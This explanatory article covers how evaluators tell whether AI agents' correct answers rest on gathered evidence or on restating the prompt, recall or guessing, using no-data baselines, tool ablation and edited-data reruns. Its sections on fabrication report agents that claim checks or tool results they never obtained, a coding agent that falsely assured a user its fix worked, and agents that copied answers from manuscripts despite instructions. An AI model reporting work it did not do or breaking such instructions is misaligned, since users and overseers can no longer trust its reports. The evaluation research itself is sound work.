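# Telling Evidence Gathering Apart from Restating the Prompt in Agent Evaluations

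## What does it mean for a conclusion to rest on gathered evidence?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, calls a tool such as a database query, a web search or a short program, reads the result, then either calls another tool or gives its answer. Companies and researchers use agents to investigate security alerts, repair software, analyse scientific data and audit other AI models. People who read the answer generally assume it came from the investigation. But an agent can also be right by rewording its instructions, recalling the answer from training, or guessing. To tell these cases apart, evaluators take away the agent's tools or data, alter the evidence or the instructions, read the record of the run, or trace each claim back to a tool's output.

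The prompt is everything the agent receives before its first action, including instructions, the text of the task, an alert or a bug report, and any hints. An observation is what a tool call returns. The trajectory is the full record of a run, in order, with the agent's own text, its tool calls and the observations. Some parts of that record deserve more trust than others. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the plan and the report, which the agent wrote, from the log of tool calls it executed. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked the flight, which is true only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

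To grade a run, evaluators usually compare the answer with a reference answer, called the key. When answers are free text, they often have a judge make the comparison, where the judge is a second language model that grades the answer or the whole trajectory.

Some notation helps. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, write x for the task, E for the data, uᵢ for the agent's i-th tool call and oᵢ for the observation it returns. The trajectory τ and the answer a are then:

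τ = (u₁, o₁, …, uₙ, oₙ), where oᵢ = Exec(uᵢ, E), and a = π(x, τ)

Exec runs the tool call on the data, and π is the agent, including whatever its model learned in training. The formula for the answer a does not include the data E, so the data can affect the answer only through the observations. An agent that never makes a query therefore cannot have learned anything from the data. A correct answer is hard to interpret because it also depends on the task x and the training inside π, and either alone may be enough to produce it.

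### Ways to a correct answer

Most evaluations of investigative work are meant to test derivation, in which the agent obtains observations and works out the answer from them. Derivation normally starts from the prompt, which supplies the name the agent searches for, and it can end in a "no". In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) considers an agent that has to say whether anyone wrote a postmortem after an incident. "No" may be true, but an agent that searched only the ticket system has not established it. An empty search result is evidence of absence only if the search covered the places where the document ought to be.

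If the prompt contains all or most of the answer, an agent can restate it without making any observations. For example, a security alert may name the affected user, or a bug report may name the faulty function. A grader that checks for those names will find them in the restated answer.

An agent can recall an answer from its training. This is especially likely in tests built from published research, because the paper may be in the model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes agents that study the inner workings of a language model and earn credit when their explanation matches one from earlier work. Only a few such explanations are well established, so an agent can remember the right one, or make an informed guess, without running an experiment. Reading the agent's text is not enough to rule out recall, since Claude showed signs of having memorised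 one of the tasks but did not say that it recognised it.

Agents can pass some tasks by guessing. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, warns that agents can guess yes-or-no answers and empty sets, and that a total can come out right by coincidence. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates how easily tasks can be guessed on a scale from 0 to 3. A task reaches 2 when uninformed guesses, or guesses from surface features, would pass at least about one time in ten. On multiple-choice questions, an agent can also reject the options it knows are wrong and take what is left.

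Finally, an agent can give a correct answer but fabricate the support for it, reporting a check it never ran or a result no tool returned. The answer came from somewhere else, such as memory or a guess, but the fabrication makes it look as if it rests on gathered evidence. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated when the agent obtained no tool output but its answer still asserts an action or result from a tool. In an experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents fabricated more often when a tool returned a misleading partial result (35.2% of runs) than when it returned an explicit denial (16.0%).

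### Why the score credits them alike

Agent benchmarks typically report only whether an agent passed or failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this threatens the benchmarks' credibility. The score compares only the final answer with the key, so two runs that end in the same answer get the same mark, even if their trajectories differ. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) says that ordinary accuracy cannot separate agents that solved the problem from agents that came across the answer during the test.

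Adding a judge does not necessarily show whether a conclusion rests on gathered evidence. The judge in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) is given the question, the reference answer and the agent's final answer, but is deliberately not shown the evidence the agent retrieved. In one of Flynt's case studies, two judges scored a plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

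One item in Zhang and Li's study suggests that agents can reach the same correct answer in different ways. The question asks which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a dataset of human tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1, a standard marker for those cells, and all sixteen runs gave it. Zhang and Li then ran the same agents on a file from which they had deleted PECAM1, and on another in which they had swapped its values with those of the gene PAX7, so that the data now supported PAX7. One agent remarked that PECAM1 was missing from the file and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". Judging by the responses, three of the sixteen correct answers fitted derivation, two fitted elimination and eleven fitted recall. These are patterns of behaviour, and nobody observed the recall itself.

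Any of these runs would satisfy someone who only wants to know the marker. The problem arises when people use the score to measure how well agents analyse data, because they then expect similar accuracy on datasets whose results nobody has published. On 18 questions of this kind, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. When Zhang and Li credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when they removed the evidence and followed the evidence when they reversed it, accuracy fell to 41%.

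### An invented example

The following case is invented. A company's mail filter raises an alert, and an agent receives this prompt:

> Mail filter alert, 3 March, 09:14. A suspicious email from "Parcel Notice Billing" reached the user j.marsh. Find out whether an attacker has taken over the account, and report your findings.

An attacker has taken over the account. Two agents investigate, both reach that conclusion, and both get full marks for it. The agent that wrote Report A made no tool calls, while the one that wrote Report B made two, querying the sign-in log and then the audit log, which records changes to accounts.

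| | Sentence in the report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | On the morning of 3 March an untrusted sender contacted j.marsh by email. | Restatement, reworded |
| A2 | The message showed signs of malicious intent. | Restatement: "suspicious" in other words |
| A3 | Attackers use emails like this to steal passwords. | Recall |
| A4 | The sign-in log confirms unauthorised access. | Fabrication: the agent never queried the log |
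| A5 | An attacker has taken over the account. | Guess, and correct |
| B1 | A suspicious email from "Parcel Notice Billing" reached j.marsh at 09:14. | Restatement, copied |
| B2 | At 09:31 someone signed in from 203.0.113.7, an address the account had not used in the previous 90 days. | Observation from the sign-in log |
| B3 | At 09:36 a new rule began forwarding all of the user's mail to an outside address. | Observation from the audit log |
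| B4 | An attacker has taken over the account. | Derivation from B2 and B3 |
| B5 | The attacker got the password through the email. | Guess: neither log shows whether j.marsh opened it |

A5 and B4 make the same claim, but only B4 is supported by evidence. Report B also has flaws, which is a reason to examine reports claim by claim.

B1 comes straight from the alert, which is fine because readers of the report need to know what set off the investigation. The problem with A2 is that it presents the prompt's content as a finding. It reads like the result of inspecting the message, but the agent inspected nothing. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark with similarly thin alerts, instructs its judge that merely repeating the alert does not count as a finding.

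### Obtained, supported, dependent

"Based on evidence" can mean three things, which need different checks. A claim is obtained if the agent received the evidence for it during the run. It is supported if the evidence justifies it. It is dependent if the agent would have made a different claim given different evidence.

An evaluator can check the trajectory to see whether an agent obtained the evidence. For B2, the evaluator looks for the sign-in query and for the 09:31 entry in its results; for A4, there is no query to find. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agent runs, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the software around the agent can log directly which call produced each output and which outputs went into each step. An agent's own citation is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that the agent asserted a link.

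A person or a judge model has to compare the claim with the observation and judge whether the observation supports it, which they can do without knowing how the agent behaved. Wang and colleagues add that evaluators must fix in advance how strong the support has to be. B5 fails this check, as do many real reports. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent started a plugin in isolation with a mock client, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would now start normally, but it still hung on the user's next attempt. The test had not shown that the plugin would start with the real client. A supported conclusion can also be false. For example, if a tool silently cuts off half the rows of a table, a total computed from the remaining rows is faithful to what the agent received but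 wrong for the full table.

Dependence is the hardest to test because it concerns runs that did not happen. To find out whether B4 depends on the logs, an evaluator would replace the 09:31 entry with an ordinary sign-in from the office, delete the forwarding rule, and run the agent again. If the verdict is still "taken over", it did not depend on the logs. Zhang and Li prove that no evaluator can determine dependence from a single run, so reading the original trajectory more closely is no substitute. An easier check, the no-evidence baseline, removes the tools or data altogether and measures how often the agent is still right. It shows how much of a benchmark's score depends on the data, but not which answers do.

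A claim can have any one of these properties without the others. A5 is supported by log entries that its author never saw. An agent can take in ten documents and depend on only one, so *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a method for evaluating agent memory, checks which of the stored entries delivered to an agent it acted on. A decision can also depend on a tool's output that does nothing to justify it. An evaluator who has established one property should therefore be cautious about claiming another. For example, a trajectory full of relevant queries shows that the agent obtained evidence, but not that its conclusion depends on that evidence or is supported by it.

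### An answer both known and found

Suppose an agent knows from training that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, measures it in the data anyway, gets the expected result and answers PECAM1. The agent obtained the evidence, and the evidence supports the answer. But if an evaluator deletes the data, the agent still gives the same answer, so the answer fails a simple withdrawal test for dependence on the data. That seems harsh on an agent that did the analysis properly.

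Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation separates the good reasons that help to justify a person's belief from those the person merely possesses. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes one account on which a belief rests on a reason roughly if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. Someone with two sufficient reasons can lose either and keep the belief, so the account seems to imply that the belief rests on neither. An agent is in the same position when its memory and its measurement are each sufficient for its conclusion.

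Reversing the evidence is more informative here than removing it. If the data now favour PAX7, an agent that was checking its memory against them has reason to change its answer, or at least to report a conflict. An agent that treated the analysis as a formality will still answer PECAM1. Zhang and Li build their measure along these lines. It does not penalise prior knowledge and tests only whether the answer remains responsive to the evidence in the current run. When the evidence is missing, they accept an explicit statement that the data are insufficient to decide, so a knowledgeable agent can pass that part of the test by saying so.

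On reversed evidence, Zhang and Li are stricter and require the agent to adopt the answer that the data now favour, which is debatable. PAX7 is a well-known marker of muscle stem cells, and a biologist who saw it appear in the lining of blood vessels might well suspect a mislabelled file. Zhang and Li grant that a scientist could reasonably distrust such data. An agent that keeps the original answer, PECAM1, and explains that the data contradict it has arguably taken the evidence into account, even though the measure counts it as a failure. It is much harder to argue this for an agent that keeps PECAM1 without mentioning the conflict, as most of the runs that kept the original answer did.

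The same difficulty arises with the invented alert. An agent may expect from the outset that a flagged email means a stolen account, then query both logs and find the entries that confirm it. Its report could match Report B word for word. Only a rerun with clean logs would show whether the agent was willing to conclude that the account was untouched.

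## How well can an agent do when its tools or data are taken away?

An evaluator measures the no-evidence baseline in four steps:

1. Run the agent on the benchmark as usual and record its score.
2. Remove the evidence, meaning the data files, logs, search tool or whatever else the agent is supposed to investigate. Leave the rest of the prompt as it was.
3. Require an answer to every question, even if it is a guess. Otherwise an agent that declines to answer will look as if it knew nothing.
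4. Grade the answers with the same key and compare the two scores.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 alerts like the invented one about j.marsh, of which 70 are real takeovers and 30 are false alarms. An agent with no logs that always answers "taken over" scores 70%. The evaluator therefore also needs to know the score from always giving the most common answer, or from picking options at random. Only a result above that level suggests that the agent got something from the prompt or from memory.

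### Tests with half the input hidden

The idea comes from research on language benchmarks. In one popular task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise it should have been right about a third of the time, but it was right about 67% of the time on one large dataset. The people paid to write the hypotheses had left clues in their wording, often using words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction.

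*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On several of them, its models scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) hid either the question or the passage from models. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories, models given only the passage were still more than 50% accurate.

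These researchers trained their models on each benchmark's own examples, so the models could learn any shortcuts it contained. Evaluators of agents usually skip that training and run the agent without its tools. A low score is then weaker evidence that the benchmark has no shortcuts, because the agent was never trained to find them.

### Guessing and copying in ReplicationBench

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied the baseline to scientific work. Its agents receive an astrophysics paper's manuscript and data, and have to reproduce the paper's numerical results by writing and running code. There are 111 tasks from 20 papers. One of the easier ones is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. An agent gets credit for a task only if every number falls within a set tolerance. Since the papers are public, an agent might remember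 the results. Experts who read early runs had also noticed agents making up answers, sometimes as a "best-guess fallback" when the analysis failed.

To estimate how much this could inflate the scores, Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and forced the agents to guess. All seven models scored under 9%. They call this score a memorization rate, although the agents could also have guessed correctly from clues in the manuscript.

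Ye and colleagues measured copying directly in a separate test. Normally, a language model replaces numbers in the manuscript that would reveal the answers with placeholders. For this test, they ran the agents once with those numbers left in, while still instructing them to compute everything and never fall back on values quoted from the paper.

| Model | Normal score | No code execution | Answers left in the manuscript |
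|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8–2.5% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 5.9–6.0% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 7.6–8.1% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 4.1–5.4% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.0–5.1% | 19% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.0–8.3% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 7.1–8.0% | 23% |

(The ranges in the third column cover runs with and without extended reasoning.)

Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their setup, but caution that the baseline rate is not a strict upper bound. The baseline rates are low, but so are the normal scores. The baseline is about half the normal score for o3 and about an eighth for GPT-5. This doesn't mean that o3 guessed half of its correct answers, because agents in normal runs had instructions to return nothing when they could not compute a result, and the final runs showed no evidence of guessing. But if agents started guessing, o3's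 score would be much less informative than GPT-5's.

The paper's text reports that copying gained "certain agents" 15 to 20 points or more. In the scores by model, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained that much, rising from 19% to 46%. Three others gained 7 to 9 points, and the remaining three lost 2 or 3, which is about the normal variation between runs. With a single run per model, the smaller differences are weak evidence of an effect. Sonnet's gain is hard to explain except by restatement, since the manuscript is part of the prompt. Agents often copied after several failed attempts at the computation, so an agent may first try to derive an answer and then restate one when its code doesn't work.

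Forcing a guess shows what an agent could get right without computing anything, while leaving the answers in tests whether it will copy them, even when told not to.

### Evidence gain and its bounds

The evidence gain is the accuracy with the data minus the accuracy without it:

G = A₁ − A₀

Suppose the agent with the 100 invented alerts scores 90% with the logs and 70% without them, an evidence gain of 20 points. The agent could have needed the logs for anywhere from 20 to 30 of the alerts.

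Without logs, the agent always answers "taken over", so it gets the 70 takeovers right and the 30 false alarms wrong. With logs, it makes ten mistakes. If all ten are false alarms that it called takeovers, the logs helped on the other 20 false alarms and hurt on none of the alerts. If all ten are takeovers that it missed, the logs helped on all 30 false alarms and hurt on 10 takeovers. The net gain is 20 alerts in both cases.

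| | Mistakes are all false alarms | Mistakes are all takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without logs | 70 | 60 |
| Right only with logs | 20 | 30 |
| Right only without logs | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong both times | 10 | 0 |

In general, if B is the share of items that are right with the data and wrong without it, then:

max(0, A₁ − A₀) ≤ B ≤ min(A₁, 1 − A₀)

An evaluator with each item's result can count B instead of bounding it, although chance differences between runs will affect the count.

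The share of answers that the agent derived from the data could be much larger than B, even if B were known exactly. On the 70 takeovers, the agent may have derived the verdict from the logs every time, as in Report B, but it would have been right without them, so none of this work counts towards the gain. The same goes for Zhang and Li's questions about gene data, where a high baseline leaves a gain of only 12 points. A high baseline shows that the agent didn't need the evidence to get its score, but the agent may still have used the evidence when it had it.

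The share could also be smaller than B. Suppose the benchmark's builder generated log entries only for real attacks, leaving the logs for false alarms empty. An agent without logs can't tell the two apart, but an agent with logs can get every alert right just by checking whether the file is empty. The baseline would be low and the gain large, even though the agent would have learned nothing about how to investigate an account.

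In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made this argument about the earlier language tests. They built artificial datasets in which a trivial pattern gives away the answer, but only to a model that sees the whole input. Suppose, for example, that the answer is "yes" whenever two sentences begin with the same letter. A model would have to see both sentences to use that pattern. They also found such patterns in a real dataset, whose examples each pair a premise with a hypothesis. Other researchers had labelled some of these examples "hard" because models that saw only the hypothesis got them wrong. Adding trivial patterns from the premise solved 15% of the hard examples.

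A baseline can also be low for mundane reasons. If an agent's instructions describe a tool it no longer has, it may answer in the wrong format or waste turns trying to call the tool. Reading a few failed runs will usually reveal this.

### What a tool does and what it shows

Evaluators also remove tools one at a time to find out which ones an agent depends on, a method called ablation. But many tools, such as a file viewer in a coding agent, both perform a task and give the agent information about its environment. When the score drops after such a tool is removed, it is unclear which loss caused the drop.

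Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, separated the two in an agent that answers questions by writing SQL database queries. The agent works with a business vocabulary of readable names, but its queries need the physical names of the tables and columns, which may be different. One of its tools, the translator, takes a structured request in the business vocabulary and returns SQL. The instructions forbid the agent to look at the database's catalogue, so the translator's output is also the only place where it can see the physical names.

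The study compares three main conditions. In the first the agent has the translator, and in the second it has nothing in the translator's place. In the third it has a read-only lookup, which returns the physical table and column behind each business name but writes no SQL. If SR is the success rate, the effect of removing the translator splits into two parts:

SR(translator) − SR(nothing) = [SR(translator) − SR(lookup)] + [SR(lookup) − SR(nothing)]

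The first bracket is the contribution of the translation itself, and the second is the value of seeing the names. The split is meaningful only if the lookup shows the agent about as much as the translator does, so Khoeurn and colleagues measured this from the logs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on SQLite databases, the agent saw an average of 19.7 columns in both conditions. With the translator, these included 90% of the columns it needed, compared with 92% with the lookup.

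They used 332 tasks on two database systems, SQLite and BigQuery, and ran every condition three times. Four of their eight settings are below, with success rates in percent and differences in percentage points.

| Setting | Translator | Lookup | Nothing | Effect of ablation | Translation itself | Seeing the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
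| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8 | 83.1 | 58.2 | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0 | 57.9 | 9.6 | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with renamed columns | 79.0 | 87.4 | 22.2 | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |

On BigQuery, seeing the names raised Gemini's score by 24.9 points, but having to get them through the translator lowered it by 18.3. The two effects nearly cancelled, so removing the translator lowered the score by only 6.6 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). An evaluator who measured only this drop would wrongly conclude that the tool hardly mattered. The lookup beat the translator in all eight settings, significantly in six.

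One BigQuery task shows how the translator could do harm. The agent had to find which port in a certain region, inside a US state, was most often within the wind radius of named storms, which required three tables. The translator showed the agent one table, rejected its next request and then silently dropped the part about states. The agent tried to look at the catalogue, which ended the run. With the lookup, the agent requested seven names in one call and wrote the query itself. It solved the task in all three runs with the lookup and in none with the translator.

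The last row of the table shows the effect of guessing. In the original SQLite databases, the physical names resemble the business names, so an agent with neither tool could often guess them, or perhaps remember them, since the databases are public. Khoeurn and colleagues made copies in which every table and column name was a meaningless code. Gemini's success rate with neither tool fell from 76.8% to 22.2%, and the remaining successes came from sample queries in the documentation that contained the new codes. The agent failed all 24 tasks where it could see none of the codes. In the ablation, the translator went from nearly irrelevant to indispensable because the agent could no longer easily guess what the tool would have shown it, not because the translation itself had become more useful.

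The negative effect of translation is specific to this translator, which could not express many queries and failed to compile some of the metrics it offered. A better translator might help. The comparison is also imperfect because the lookup and the translator had different instructions and output formats. But a shorter prompt with no worked examples made the translator look worse.

Results also vary by chance. When Khoeurn and colleagues reran the full Gemini agent on SQLite with nothing changed, 19–20% of the tasks had a different outcome from one run to the next. An evaluator who compared one run with the evidence and one without would therefore find roughly one task in ten solved only with the evidence, even if removing it had no effect. Averaging several runs of each condition reduces this problem.

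### Closed-book controls for literature search

For agents that search the scientific literature, the no-evidence baseline is a closed-book test, in which the agent must answer from memory. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked researchers which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, their projects. An agent gets the research question as it stood at the project's start and must find those papers in a collection of about 191,000.

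In the closed-book version, Gemini 3.7 Flash received the title and abstract of the finished paper and named up to 30 papers from memory. Its top 20 contained 31% of the papers the researchers had credited for the main question of a project, and 24% for questions about particular subfields. A search agent that also had the title and abstract found 50% and 49%, so searching added 19 points on the main questions. The ordinary search agent, which didn't have them, found 39% and 47%, so comparing it with the closed-book model would understate the gain on the main questions as 8 points.

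Even 31% may overstate what the model remembered. Kim and colleagues searched the collection for each title the model named and took the top result, however poor the match, so a vague or invented title could still lead to a correct paper.

The gain also depended on the model. Among three versions of GPT-5.6 given the same title and abstract, search added 25 points on the main questions for the smallest version with its reasoning turned off. For the stronger versions, the difference was within the noise. A no-evidence baseline measured on last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to this year's. The stronger models' better closed-book scores could come from memorisation, but Kim and colleagues note that general ability would explain them equally well.

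In some tasks, supplying evidence makes no measurable difference. In *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), models proposed research hypotheses, which a panel of language models scored from 1 to 10. In the closed-book control, 28 models received only the name of a field and a subfield, and their hypotheses averaged 4.82. They averaged 4.72 when given a set of relevant papers, which is not significantly different, and 5.05 when they searched for papers themselves, a small but statistically significant improvement.

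One explanation is that the agents found better papers than the ones in the prepared set. To test this, Mo and colleagues gave the papers each agent had found back to the same model as a reading list, without letting it search. This raised scores by only 0.08 over the prepared set, which could be chance, while the full search process scored another 0.26 higher. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model received the papers without searching, whereas in the database study, giving the agent the information without the tool more than made up for the tool's removal. Searching may have helped partly because it let the agent work over several turns and revise its idea along the way, which reading a list in one pass did not. Mo and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the searching itself.

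## Does the answer change when the evidence changes?

An evaluator has to change the data and rerun the agent to learn whether a particular answer depended on the data. Zhang and Li construct two agents that look the same, which proves that a single run is not enough.

The invented agent that wrote Report B found a strange sign-in and a new forwarding rule in the logs. Suppose it would have concluded that the account was untouched if the logs had been clean. Suppose also that a second agent makes the same queries and writes the same report when it finds those entries, but still writes "taken over" when the logs are clean. On the original logs, the two agents produce the same trajectory τ and the same answer a. An evaluator who grades them from τ, a and the key k has identical information about both and must give them the same grade, although only the first agent's verdict depends on the logs.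 Anyone can construct such a double for any run, so no method of grading one run on the original data can establish that the answer depends on the evidence.

The proof shows only that a trajectory cannot establish dependence with certainty. A trajectory could still be good evidence of dependence if evaluators knew which behaviour usually accompanies it, but they would first have to rerun similar agents on changed data to learn this. The proof also does not show how common the deceptive double is in practice, which only experiments can determine.

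### Null edits, withdrawals and flips

Rerunning an agent on changed data is informative only if the evaluator knows which answer the changed data support. So before running any agents, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic for each question, which is computed directly from the files and determines which option the data support. For the question about endothelial cells in tendon, the statistic is a gene's average activity in those cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value in the original file, so the original data support PECAM1.

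They then edited the files in three ways:

- A null edit leaves the supported answer as it was. Zhang and Li shuffled the order of the cells and genes and gave the cells and donors new labels.
- A withdrawal removes the support for the answer. Depending on the question, they deleted the gene, removed a group of patients needed for a comparison, or made the competing cell types equally common.
- A flip makes the data support a different option. They swapped the values of two genes, moved a gene's activity from one cell type to another, or removed many of the cells of one type.

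After each edit, they recomputed the statistic for both the raw counts and the processed values to check that it had changed, or stayed the same, as intended. The files store the same measurements in several places, so an agent might otherwise find the original values in a copy that the edit had missed.

An agent can also detect an edit from clues unrelated to biology. During development, one agent found a compressed file's old name in its gzip header, a short block of information at the start of the file, and worked out that Zhang and Li had swapped two groups. Some files also contained summaries computed before the edit. Zhang and Li therefore ran all versions of the files, including the originals, through the same program, which deletes such summaries and writes uniform headers, so that the versions would differ only in the evidence.

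Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) had already tried one such edit in *scBench-Long*, swapping two labels in a dataset of tumour and immune cells. Many models changed the result back to match the expected biology. Zhang and Li turned this into a systematic test, with a null edit as a control and a verified answer for each flip. Evaluators can make similar edits for agents that don't analyse data files, for example by hiding the relevant web pages from a search agent or renaming the contents of a code repository.

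### Scoring the paired runs

Write a(E) for the agent's answer on the original data E, and a(N), a(W) and a(F) for its answers on the null, withdrawn and flipped versions. Let k be the original key and k′ the answer that the flipped data support. Each agent also had to rate how well the data supported its answer, and Zhang and Li count a flag when it reported that they did not. The basic measures are:

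- Invariance = Pr[a(N) = a(E)]
- Response to withdrawal = Pr[a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)]
- Response to a flip = Pr[a(F) = k′]

An agent that always answers PECAM1 has perfect invariance, so invariance means little without the other two. Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of cases in which the agent is right on the original data and also responds to both of the edits that change the evidence:

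EGA = Pr[a(E) = k and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(F) = k′]

A strict version requires a flag after the withdrawal, because an agent could change its answer for no good reason.

The same runs divide the correct answers by the route that probably led to them:

| | Follows the flip | Keeps the key after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the withdrawal | Derived | Reacts to withdrawal only |
| Does not react to the withdrawal | Eliminated | Recalled |

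A remaining category covers runs that chose a third option after the flip or gave no answer. Ordinary accuracy is the sum of all five categories, and EGA is only the derived part.

The sixteen runs on the tendon question came out as follows:

| Runs | Original and null versions | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a flag | PAX7 | Derived |
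| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | Eliminated |
| All others (11 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | Recalled |

EGA on this question is therefore 3 out of 16. Haiku also chose PECAM1 after the deletion, since it had to choose something, but it earns credit for reporting that the data were insufficient to answer the question. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but rated the data as partially supporting its answer, which doesn't count as a flag. That rating is defensible because the file still contained the other three genes and could help rule them out.

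### What the agents did

Most of the questions came from BAISBench, described in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Its 193 multiple-choice questions are based on the conclusions of published single-cell studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. A single statistic could settle only 22 of the questions. Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer key, which left 18 questions from 13 studies. They added four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of synthetic genetics data with known true values.

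They ran three Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT-5.6 models in Codex CLI, three times each on every version of the data. They also ran Claude Sonnet 5 once per version in Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research. Every run started in a fresh workspace without web access. An audit of all 2,944 runs found no attempt to reach the network, the answer keys or another run's files.

The results for the 18 BAISBench questions, in percent, are:

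| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit kept after withdrawal | Followed the flip | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | – | 72 | 67 | 39 |
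| Average of the three Claude Code agents | 95 | 83 | 77 | 61 | 41 |

Null edits changed the Claude Code agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did (98% agreement in both cases), so the other changes are not just noise.

After a withdrawal, the Claude agents kept 77% of the benchmark's credit. In only 35% of these runs, they reported that the data could not decide the question, and in 84% of those they still gave the original key. For four of the five agents with a no-data score, the credit kept after withdrawal is within two points of that score, as if all the data had been removed. The withdrawals therefore add little to what the no-data baseline already showed about the overall score. The flips add more, because they test whether an agent that could have answered from memory will change its answer when the data contradict that memory.

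The Claude agents followed 61% of the flips and gave the original answer in 30% of the runs. In some of those runs, the agent openly rejected the changed data. For example, Sonnet found that the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods from general knowledge.

The ranking by EGA is almost the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, while Sonnet answered every question correctly and had the lowest EGA. With only six agents, this reversal isn't statistically significant. Haiku's lead comes partly from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't say that evidence was missing. All the agents score between 17% and 28% on the strict version of EGA.

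### Hiding the gene names

An agent might fail to follow a flip because it can't analyse the data well enough to detect it, or because it relies more on what it already knows than on the data. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions that name genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, using the same codes in the data, the question, the options and the background text. The measurements were unchanged, but an agent could no longer recall what a gene does.

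| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Credit kept after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

When the agents couldn't recognise the genes, they followed nearly every flip, so they could do the analysis. The GPT agents changed in the same way. One question remained easy without data because the models recognised the study from its background text, but leaving that question out makes little difference.

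If knowledge competes with the data, agents should follow fewer flips on questions they can answer from memory. But they followed 62% of flips when their no-data answer was correct and 57% when it was wrong. The second figure depends on few questions, because there were only three of the 18 that agents usually got wrong without data. They followed every flip on two of these and none on the third, which has a second defensible analysis. The experiment with hidden names is a better test because it changes what the agent can recognise while keeping the questions the same.

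Agents can fail to use their evidence even when they have no prior knowledge to fall back on. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms with invented genes and a hidden fault, which agents had to identify by experiment. In 91% of sessions where another fault could also explain the symptoms, the agents ran at least one experiment that could tell the two apart. They named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions with such an experiment. In one session, an agent tested a suspect gene in three ways, got evidence against it each time, and still blamed it 14 experiments later.

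Gogleva and colleagues then gave models a complete record of experiments and asked which of two faults was responsible. The models were right 88–100% of the time when the record included the result to expect from each fault, but only 51–74% when they had to work out those results themselves. An unchanged answer after a flip therefore doesn't prove recall, because the agent may have seen the new evidence and failed to work out what it implied.

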